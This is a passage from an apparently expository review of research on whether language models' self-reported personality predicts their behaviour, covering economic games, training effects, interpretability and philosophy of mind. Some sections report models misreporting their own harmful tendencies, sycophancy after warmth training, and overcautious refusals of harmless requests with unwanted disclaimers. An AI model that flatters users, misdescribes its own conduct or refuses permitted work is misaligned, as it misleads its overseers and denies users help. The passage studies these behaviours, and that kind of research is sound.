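Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 detailed personas to see whether a fixed identity would restore the link between self-reports and behavior. Self-reports became more stable across conversations in three-quarters of cases, but the personas did not restore the link in any model. The correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

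Testing in separate conversations is more useful for a company that wants to screen a model before releasing it, since customers won't start their chats with a questionnaire. But it makes the comparison with people a little unfair. A person can remember an intention she stated days earlier, and having said it aloud may help her stick to it. The human figure of 0.47 includes any such effect, but a model in a new conversation has no record of what it said.

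### When an agreeable persona disobeys

Persona prompts can change a model's behaviour a great deal, though not always as the trait would in people. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) set models' traits with the graded adjectives used by Serapio-García and colleagues, and the models' questionnaire scores followed the requested levels. They then had the models act as responders in the ultimatum game and as participants in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks.

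In the cited human studies, more agreeable and more open people accept more unfair offers. Raising agreeableness made all seven models accept more of them, as in people, but raising openness made the models accept fewer.

The reversal was larger in Milgram's experiment. Laurent Bègue and colleagues found that people who were more agreeable or conscientious gave stronger shocks. When models played the teacher, who gives the shocks, conscientiousness made no significant difference, and the most agreeable teachers stopped much earlier.

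| Average level at which the teacher stopped | Least agreeable | No persona | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

Agreeableness combines kindness and compliance, which conflict in this experiment because sparing the learner means displeasing the experimenter. Zakazov and colleagues observe that the trait worked as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was, and that agreeable teachers often apologised for the shocks. The models also wrote the experiment as a third-person story about "The Teacher". The result therefore shows how the models portray a kind character, and that portrayal is plausible but doesn't match how people behave.

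It also complicates Han and colleagues' finding that personas change what models say but hardly change what they do. A likely reason is that adjectives about kindness are clearly relevant to whether to shock someone, but much less relevant to whether to change one's mind about a moral dilemma. The human evidence for the comparison is limited, though, because the expected direction in each experiment rests mainly on one study.

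### A questionnaire written for chat models

Asking a chatbot whether it worries a lot may fail to predict what it does because worrying has nothing to do with how chatbots differ. Juan Manuel Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each. He reports in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that the answers formed five groups, which were internally consistent (alphas of at least 0.93) and reappeared when he split the data in half.

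To measure behaviour, he collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three language models rated all 2,500. Each correlation below is calculated across the 25 models.

| Tendency | A high scorer | Self-report and human ratings | Model judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
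| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The last column shows that people and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded or bold, so there were differences to predict, but the models' own answers did not reflect them. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the human raters judged it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

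The ratings contain some noise, so even a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at no more than 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the tendency. The average correlation of 0.09 is too low for this noise alone to explain.

Verbosity is a weak exception. The correlation of 0.40 comes from 25 models and has a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Models that called themselves wordy didn't write noticeably longer replies (a correlation of 0.12). The raters may have judged verbosity more by unrequested additions than by length.

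The human figure of 0.20 for broad traits is for predicting a single act. The ratings behind the models' average of 0.09 combine many replies from each model, which should make prediction easier, so the gap is probably wider than the difference between the two figures. Körner and colleagues' human judges reached 0.28 with human writers after reading just one text by each.

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A developer who used language models instead of people to check the questionnaire would have mistakenly concluded that it worked.

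### Prejudice on paper and in practice

Jana Jung and colleagues compared questionnaires with tasks users might set. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, they gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The scores were related to one another much as they are in people, with models that scored higher on sexism also tending to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47).

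The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The models' behaviour had at best a weak positive correlation with their scores on the corresponding tests. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but described female candidates with many stereotypically warm words. Within the same family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but to recommend more unequal neighbourhoods to Black and white users.

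Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. That would explain why a model looks better on the questionnaire. It could also explain the negative correlations, if developers train their larger models more carefully on such statements. However, each test had only one matching task, and counting warm words is a rough measure of sexism.

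Even when designers try to make a chatbot seem, say, outgoing or calm, its self-reports may not reliably show that personality. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots with various personality designs and examined whether self-report scales measured those personalities validly. According to Kocielnik and colleagues' summary, the chatbots' self-reports diverged from the personalities people perceived when talking to them.

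### Whose behaviour does the model describe?

A model can predict its own behavior correctly without self-knowledge. If it predicts that it would refuse to help with a crime, and it does refuse, the prediction may be based only on how AI assistants usually respond. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this by asking models the same questions about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general".

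The study used nine sets of behavioural tests, on matters such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules during a task. Each set covers many situations, and the models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way in each one. Six of the models were small or medium-sized, and the other three were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with a model's behaviour.

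| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself never predicted its behaviour better than its answers about AI in general, or other models' answers about themselves. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models, at 0.53. The three frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

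The models could have failed because they all behave alike, which would leave nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was with

individual share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the data allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the individual share is 56%. It was only about 4% on a test of which school and university subjects the models find hard, but reached about 97% on tests of following company rules while using tools. So on some tests there was plenty for a model to know about itself.

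The one clear effect of mentioning the model was on tests of harmful behaviour, where models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On one benchmark, the models denied almost everything when asked about themselves by description, but gave more varied and more accurate answers about AI in general.

*AgentHabit* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It asked 14 models how they usually handle 23 aspects of everyday tasks, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's constraints, and had them choose the best description from a list. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. But a model could beat guessing by knowing what assistants usually do. Blandfort and Pawar designed their comparison to test that possibility.

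### No traits, or the wrong questions?

Han and colleagues take the gap between models' answers and their behaviour as a sign that models lack the goals and consistent internal states behind human personality, so that their behaviour depends more on the prompt than on any trait. The results on sycophancy support this interpretation. The models' behaviour changed completely between Kocielnik and colleagues' two set-ups, so there was no consistent tendency for a questionnaire to predict.

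Other behaviour is too consistent for this to be the general explanation. Implicit bias hardly changed between conversations, human raters and model judges agreed about which models were guarded, and some of Blandfort and Pawar's tests found large differences between models. Models also varied enormously in how often they cooperated in Affonso's games. At least some models have stable tendencies, in the limited sense that their behaviour repeats.

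Poor prediction is easier to blame on the test when the test is the Big Five, which predicts specific acts poorly even in people and is subject to all the response biases that models show on questionnaires. Questions about a specific act improved prediction, and for honesty most of the improvement remained in separate conversations. But Contreras's questionnaire was about models' own habits and still failed to predict their behavior. Its direct statements and its short scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders on the same tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar let the models read the exact test questions, and the correlation was still only 0.24.

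A third explanation fits these results better, which is that models have some tendencies but mostly can't report them. People can remember what they have done, while a model in a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier ones. Blandfort and Pawar add that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own habits correctly. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting their behaviour on the kind of question they had practised. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it.

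If that is right, a poor match between questionnaire and behaviour is evidence against the questionnaire, not the games' results. GPT-4's middling agreeableness score would then give little reason to doubt its generosity in the dictator game. But none of these studies compared models' unprompted self-reports with how much they give in that game, so this link still needs a direct test.

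## What in training and inside the model produces these tendencies?

The altruistic tendency most likely comes from both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns from human writing what fair sharing is and what a kind, helpful person is like, and post-training makes it answer as such a person by default. The evidence for this is indirect. The most useful test would have a base model and its chat version play the same dictator game, but the studies below use other methods.

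### Candidate causes and what they predict

| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fairness norms in the training text | Base models already share generously, and models that learned from similar text behave alike |
| Post-training towards a helpful assistant | Chat models give more than their base models, and models differ according to how developers post-trained them |
| Recognition of a test | Generosity shrinks when the game is new or disguised |

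Training text alone can't explain the differences between models. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing, yet Affonso found very different cooperation rates, even between versions of Google's Flash models. Reasoning models also gave less than models that answer directly. Model size may explain some of these differences, but later training probably explains much of the variation.

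Models answer questionnaires differently when they recognise a test, and recognition may affect how they play games too. But recognising the dictator game doesn't by itself make a model more likely to answer "$50" than "$0". That tendency has to come from its training text or its post-training, though recognition could strengthen it.

GPT-4 overestimated how much people give in the dictator game. Its training text could explain this if people write about sharing more often than they share. But GPT-4 was already a chat model, so post-training could also have caused the error.

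### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave: Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) quotes OpenAI's aim of making its models "empathetic" and "engaging" and Anthropic's of maintaining a "warm relationship" with users. Chat models describe themselves as agreeable, which is unsurprising given these aims.

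Stated training aims are weaker evidence about how models play the games, because a player can sound friendly without giving up the half of the money that an even split requires. Mei and colleagues knew of no training aimed at such games, so if post-training does make models give more, that is probably a side effect of training for something else.

### Base models predict people slightly better

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), including several of the researchers behind Centaur, measured how post-training affects a model's fit with human behaviour. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people. The tasks range from economic games to deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word.

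The score is the average of −log(p), so lower is better. The researchers had used the same measure for Centaur. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

Post-training made the fit worse in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. Psychologists conventionally call even a gap of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.11 means that a randomly drawn score from the base model is better than one from the instruction-trained model about 53% of the time.

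The gap has grown, however. For Qwen's instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period, so the growing gap doesn't mean that language models in general are becoming less human-like.

Chat models tend to be more certain of their answers, which would hurt their scores even if they still picked the most common human response. But they also picked the person's actual response less often, so certainty isn't the whole explanation. Post-training can also improve the fit. Centaur, which was further trained on human choices, improved on its base model by an average of 0.28 in tasks it had not seen.

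The score measures how much a model differs from people, but not in which direction, and the largest losses were in reasoning and language tasks, not in games. So none of this shows that post-training makes models more generous.

### Why a nicer character can fit people less well

People don't always do what they approve of. A rater may prefer an answer that splits the money evenly but keep all of it when she plays the game herself. If post-training rewards the answers raters approve of, it moves the model away from how people behave wherever approval and behavior differ.

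Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, connect this with a known result about a standard form of post-training, which rewards the model for answers that raters like but penalises it for moving too far from the base model. The best policy under that objective is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the rewards change the model a great deal. Suppose a base model divides $100 roughly as people do, and raters' preferences give each answer the reward shown below. The figures are invented, but the calculation follows the formula.

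| Answer | Reward | Base model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $0 | 0 | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| Give $25 | 1 | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Give $50 | 2 | 30% | 65% | 86% |
| Average gift | – | $22.50 | $38 | $46 |

In the dictator game, training raises the average gift and narrows the spread, which matches what researchers see in chat models. The most likely answer also changes from $0 to $50, so the trained model predicts individual people's choices less accurately. This can happen even if raters never saw a dictator game, as long as they preferred considerate answers elsewhere and that preference carried over.

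Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on 120 pairs of base and chat models. They gave each model games up to the point where a person had to choose, then correlated the model's probabilities with the human choices. In each pair, they counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

| Human decisions | Base model wins | Chat model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of repeated game | 213 | 22 |
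| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Two-player games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Chat models predicted people better when there was no history to react to. Once a game was under way, people retaliated, built reputations and broke with approved behaviour, and base models predicted them better. For the largest models, the base models' typical advantage in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes.

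The results for games played once seem to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training worsens predictions of people's choices in every domain. The different measures may explain this. A correlation is high when a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices, while −log(p) also includes a large penalty when the model is confident and wrong.

Shapira and colleagues say that post-training makes models "normative", but they use the word both for what raters approve of and for what game theory prescribes. These can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, raters may approve of cooperation, while game theory prescribes defection. In games played once, the chat models' predictions correlated more strongly with the game-theoretic equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 and 0.28 on average). This is evidence that post-training moves models towards textbook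 answers, but not necessarily towards cooperation.

### Training on descriptions of other people

A model's trust can change even when nobody trains it to trust. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the chat model Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. One copy was trained on documents that described users as mostly wanting to help others (the prosocial version), and another on documents that described them as mostly wanting to exploit others (the antisocial version). Each set had 12,358 documents and covered the same tasks and settings. The documents gave no instructions on how a model should act.

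The training changed the models' questionnaire answers. The antisocial version scored lower on trust in people generally and higher on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. It also sent less money to strangers than the prosocial version did in a trust game with $10 to invest.

But the questionnaire and game results did not match when either version was compared with the original model. The antisocial version sent strangers more money than the original did, despite its low trust score. In a repeat of the experiment with another model, Olmo 3.1 32B, the antisocial version sent $1.10, the original $2.30 and the prosocial version $3.40, as expected. The mismatch may therefore be specific to Qwen.

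The description of the other player mattered at least as much as the training. In some conditions, the model saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had either repaid well or kept nearly everything. In others, a random device with the same record set the amount returned, and the other player still kept the rest.

| Who decides the return, and the record | Prosocial version sends | Antisocial version sends |
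|---|---|---|
| Person, repaid well | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| User of an AI assistant, repaid well | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Person, kept nearly everything | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, repaid well | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Random device, kept nearly everything | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial version's distrust was directed at people, particularly the group the documents described. It wasn't simply protecting its money, since it sent $7.19 to a device that would return very little. Its choices also didn't follow from its stated expectations. When asked what an AI user with a good record would return on the full $10, both versions answered about $15, yet the antisocial version sent only $3.70. The prosocial version's choices weren't clearly better judged, since it sent $4.30 to someone who had exploited ten previous partners.

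Kumar and colleagues also put the models in a simulated fishery, where five players share a lake and the remaining fish double each month up to a limit. Groups made up of the original model sustained the fish stock for the full 12 months in all five runs. Prosocial groups did so in 6 of 15 runs, and antisocial groups never did. One antisocial player among four originals was enough to make the stock collapse every time. Training on kind descriptions of people evidently didn't make the model cooperate better than the original.

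These experiments show that text can shape social behaviour without any ratings of answers, which supports the first candidate cause. Beliefs about users shifted noticeably even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text. But the researchers added the documents to a finished chat model, and all of them pushed in the same direction. Ordinary training text contains many conflicting accounts of human motives, so its effect could be much larger or smaller.

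### Warmth brings other behaviour with it

In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether developers can change a model's manner without changing anything else. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a language model make the chatbots' replies warmer. Its instructions were to use empathy, reassurance and an informal tone while preserving every factual detail. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten replies.

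| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary factual and medical questions | 7.4 percentage points |
| The user also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| The user also states a wrong belief | 11.0 |

The warm models were more likely than the originals to agree with a user who thought the Earth was flat, especially if the user was feeling down. All but the smallest did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so most hadn't simply lost ability. Three models trained on cold, concise rewrites did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone is unlikely to cause the errors.

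Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that warmth and accommodation go together in human writing. People soften hard truths for friends, so a model that learns to sound like a friend may also learn to avoid contradicting the user. Generosity in games could have a similar cause. If kind people in the training text also tend to share, training a model to sound kind may make it more likely to share. The experiment doesn't test this, because the models answered questions rather than dividing money.

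The side effects also depend on the training data. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to talk into producing harmful material, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that refusal rates stayed about the same. Cheung and Yang report reducing the problem by rewriting the users' messages in the training data as disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. This suggests that a model can learn to be warm without learning to give in.

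### Finding features that change giving

Training studies show what changes a model's behaviour but not what happens inside it when it chooses how much money to give. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, as it plays the dictator game.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as equal division.

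The researchers then worked in five steps:

1. They gave the model two prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish", as a description of the decision maker. It gave 49.1% of the money under the first and 22.1% under the second. With neither word, it gave 46.4%.
2. In every layer, they subtracted the activations under "selfish" from those under "generous". They scored each feature by how closely its direction matched this difference.
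3. They repeated the comparison with eight more pairs of prompts, which used other amounts and wordings. They kept features that scored highly in every pair and always pointed the same way, and selected the top 2,048, about 0.024% of the total.
4. They ran the model under one prompt but replaced the values of chosen features with those from the other prompt, a method called activation patching.
5. They combined features into a "generous minus selfish" direction and added it to the activations under the neutral prompt, which mentions neither word.

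Patching one group of about 330 features cut giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Patching an equally large random group from the remaining candidates cut it by only 0.6 points. This indicates that the first group helps cause generous choices rather than merely accompanying them.

In the last step, the new activations were

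h′ = h + αf

where h is the original list of activations, f is the generous direction and α is the strength. A positive α moved gifts towards an even split and a negative one moved them towards zero. The same direction worked in games that the researchers hadn't used to find it. As an investor in the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. It sent 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Offers in the ultimatum game and contributions to the public good also moved in the expected directions.

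The direction hardly changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't just make the model write larger numbers. That check is fairly easy to pass, though, because each puzzle has one correct answer, unlike the choice of how much to give.

The transfer between games is good evidence that the model has some shared mechanism for choices about other people's money. It is weaker evidence about why the model gives 46.4% when the prompt doesn't mention generosity, because the researchers found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish. Those features might mainly carry out that instruction. A more direct test would be to switch them off under the neutral prompt and see whether giving fell to the human level.

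The unaltered model also wasn't equally generous in every game. It gave nearly half as a dictator, but as an investor it sent much less than the 44% that people sent in Mei and colleagues' data. Shared features evidently don't guarantee the same generosity across games.

### Persona vectors and the assistant character

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a simpler method in 2025, which needs no sparse autoencoder. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The model answers questions under prompts that bring the trait out and under prompts that suppress it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

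persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Researchers can also monitor the trait during a conversation by measuring how far the activations lie along the vector. Later work extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them to adjust several traits at once. Unlike a persona prompt, steering with vectors changes the model's character without adding words to its input.

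Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to locate the character that chat models adopt by default. They had three models play 275 roles and looked for the main ways the models' activations differed between roles. In all three, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the professional end.

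The researchers repeated the procedure with 240 traits. "Generous" was among the five traits closest to the default assistant in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma 2 27B, the closest traits were calmer and more orderly, such as "methodical" and "conscientious". These results fit chat models' favourable descriptions of themselves. But Lu and colleagues did not test giving, and a model can represent its character as generous without giving more money.

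Their base-model results are the most useful for explaining the lean. They computed the assistant direction in chat models, then added it to the activations of the base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often and a religious purpose less often. After "I would describe myself as", they more often included words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Base models have no assistant character, so the direction must have drawn on ideas of helpful people that were already there. Post-training seems to select and strengthen a type of person that the model learned about from text, so the first two candidate causes would be parts of one process.

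Post-training doesn't hold the model to that character very firmly. The model's activations stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away when users described emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest user message predicted the activations' position well. A measured trait may therefore be stable in ordinary use but change in a therapy-style conversation, as happened in Khadangi and colleagues' sessions.

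A direction that matches a trait's name may not control the behaviour, either. Kumar and colleagues found that the internal difference between their prosocial and antisocial models pointed towards "altruist" and "caregiver" at one end and "saboteur" and "spy" at the other. But moving the models along the corresponding persona direction changed their trust-game investments by at most 9 cents, and limiting how far they drifted from the assistant character also made little difference. In contrast, changing Zhang and colleagues' features changes choices substantially.

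### Is the internal cause human-like?

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that models may develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology because training pushes them to act like a human-like character. The underlying paper of the same title (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A representation of fear, for example, need not work as fear does in a person. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

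In the dictator-game study, about 90% of the features that Zhang and colleagues linked to sentiment were negative, and promoted words such as "hate" and "sad". The researchers suggest that these may have more to do with avoiding feelings such as guilt than with the pleasure of giving. But if guilt made the model share, changing the features that represent bad feelings should have changed how much it gave. Changing the sentiment features had little effect on gifts, while changing those linked to strategy, which promoted words such as "split", "equal" and "zero", had a substantial effect.

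The researchers also compare the model with people, who sometimes need self-control to override a selfish impulse and share. The features that most influenced gifts were relatively more active when the model worked through multi-step problems, which might suggest deliberation. However, the researchers labelled the features by counting which benchmark questions activated each one, and they say the label doesn't establish a human-like process. Reasoning models also deliberate at much greater length and give less, which doesn't fit the comparison well.

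Zhang and colleagues found that changing the features shifts the model's choices predictably in several games, which supports the view that the model has a disposition. The researchers have not yet worked out how the features interact to produce a choice, so the results don't establish that the mechanism is human-like.

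## Can behaviour show whether a trait is real or imitated?

Behaviour can show that a chat model is generous if being generous only means sharing reliably in many different situations. If it also means caring about the other player, behaviour alone isn't enough, because a system that learned from human text could give the same answers without caring. Philosophers developed both positions decades before anyone tested chatbots for generosity. But most of them wrote about thought, belief or consciousness, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to a trait like generosity.

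### Turing's oral exam

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether a machine could do well in a text-only imitation game. He did not claim to prove that a winning machine thinks, and he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He defended the game in a reply to Professor Jefferson, who had said that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it has felt.

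Turing argued that if behaviour isn't enough evidence, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, yet we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". By this reasoning, if a machine gives us the evidence that we accept from people, we should assume that it thinks too.

Turing had a demanding test in mind, like an oral exam in which the examiner asks follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands something or has only learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined asking the sonnet-writing machine why it had compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. He thought good, sustained answers would persuade even Jefferson that the machine was doing more than playing a recording.

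Mei and colleagues' games are a weak test by this standard, because nobody questions the model about its choice. Experiments that change a game's payoffs are closer to such questioning, and GPT-4 did badly in the 11–20 game, where its choices didn't match its explanation of them.

The polite convention also doesn't extend to traits such as generosity. We assume that a stranger can think, but we want to know how she has behaved before we conclude that she is generous.

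### Does calling a model generous help to predict it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave behaviour a larger role. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, or assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. Or we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He calls the third way the intentional strategy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

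1. The intentional strategy predicts some systems well and others badly.
2. How well it works for a given system is an objective fact, even though we are free to use it or not.
3. There is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable in this way.
4. So any system that the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires.

The third premise is the controversial one. If we accept it for traits as well, the question about chat models becomes whether calling a model fair or generous predicts what it does, which is an empirical question.

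As a small test, the table compares GPT-4's typical choices in Mei and colleagues' games with what three possible motives predict. As banker, GPT-4 received three times what the investor sent, and the investor kept the rest of the original $100.

| GPT-4's role | Typical choice | If it wants equal final amounts | If it wants equal shares of the profit | If it halves the sum in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
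| Dictator | Give $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Banker, investor sent $10 | Return $20 | $0 | $20 | $15 |
| Banker, investor sent $50 | Return $100 | $50 | $100 | $75 |
| Banker, investor sent $100 | Return $150 | $150 | $200 | $150 |

No single motive predicts all four choices. Describing GPT-4 as loosely "fair-minded" works better, since it implies that GPT-4 will neither keep everything nor give everything away. Dennett would count this as a partial success. He points out that a chess player using the intentional strategy often can't predict an opponent's exact move but can narrow dozens of legal moves to a few likely ones. He also accepts that when the strategy doesn't settle exactly what someone believes or wants, there may be no fact about it.

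Dennett does not accept explanations that would fit any behaviour. His example is a lectern that supposedly stays still because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. Mei and colleagues' simplest utility formula has the same problem in the dictator game, where equal weights on the two players' payoffs fit every possible gift.

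Predicting behaviour across different studies is a harder test of a trait. "Cooperative" describes GPT-4o well throughout Li and Shirado's games, but it fails for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which nearly always cooperated in their prisoner's dilemma and rarely did in Affonso's games. Big Five scores hardly predict behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the best guide to one model's behaviour was the average behaviour of the others, so knowing that a model is a chat assistant may help us predict its behaviour more than a description of its individual character would.

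Traits may capture a real pattern in a language model's behaviour, even though a computer running the same network can calculate the probability of every token without them. Dennett makes a similar argument about Martians who predict human behaviour from the movements of particles. He thinks they would miss a real pattern, because a stockbroker can place the same order with many different sounds and finger movements. A model splitting $100 can likewise give the same amount by writing "$50", "half" or "an even split", although the token probabilities differ.

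Dispositional accounts also define mental properties through behaviour, but they don't require the system to be rational. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that calling glass brittle only means that it breaks easily, and that mental descriptions similarly concern what a person would do in various circumstances. On this view, a model is generous if it would share in enough of the situations where it could. A model that always gives half out of crude habit could count as generous, as long as the habit extended well beyond the dictator game.

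Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a broader account since 2002. On his view, having an attitude means matching, closely enough, the pattern of actions, thoughts and feelings that people associate with it. When a person matches only part of the pattern, it isn't quite right to say either that she has the attitude or that she lacks it. GPT-4's generosity would be such a case, because GPT-4 divides money evenly but nobody has shown that it has the feelings associated with generosity.

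### A lookup table would pass the 2024 test

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no pattern of behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with the conversation so far, and prints its next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

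He supports this with a story about a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own ability, and we stop being impressed once we learn how he does it.

Passing Mei and colleagues' test takes a far smaller machine than Block's. Because the more common human choice wins each comparison, a table listing the most common human choice for each of the eight roles would never lose. The results for three of the roles follow from the published figures:

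| Role | Entry in the table | Table wins | Ties | Table loses | GPT-4 loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Give $0 (almost certainly) | 66% | 34% | 0% | 33.9% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | Offer $50 | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | Defect | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% | 50.3% |

An index card with eight entries would therefore pass more convincingly than GPT-4 did. Comparing the full spread of choices wouldn't help much either, because the card could list several options with their human probabilities, and its owner could roll dice to choose among them. For five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a fixed strategy needs an entry for every sequence of moves the partner could have made before each round, which comes to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 entries. Ten rounds need 1,023. A personality questionnaire with 50 statements needs 50 entries, and the card's answers would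 produce the same profile on every retest.

The card's choices look like those of a selfish but prudent player, who keeps everything in the dictator game and offers half when the other player can refuse. But nobody would call the card selfish, because its entries describe what people chose and it has no tendencies outside the listed games.

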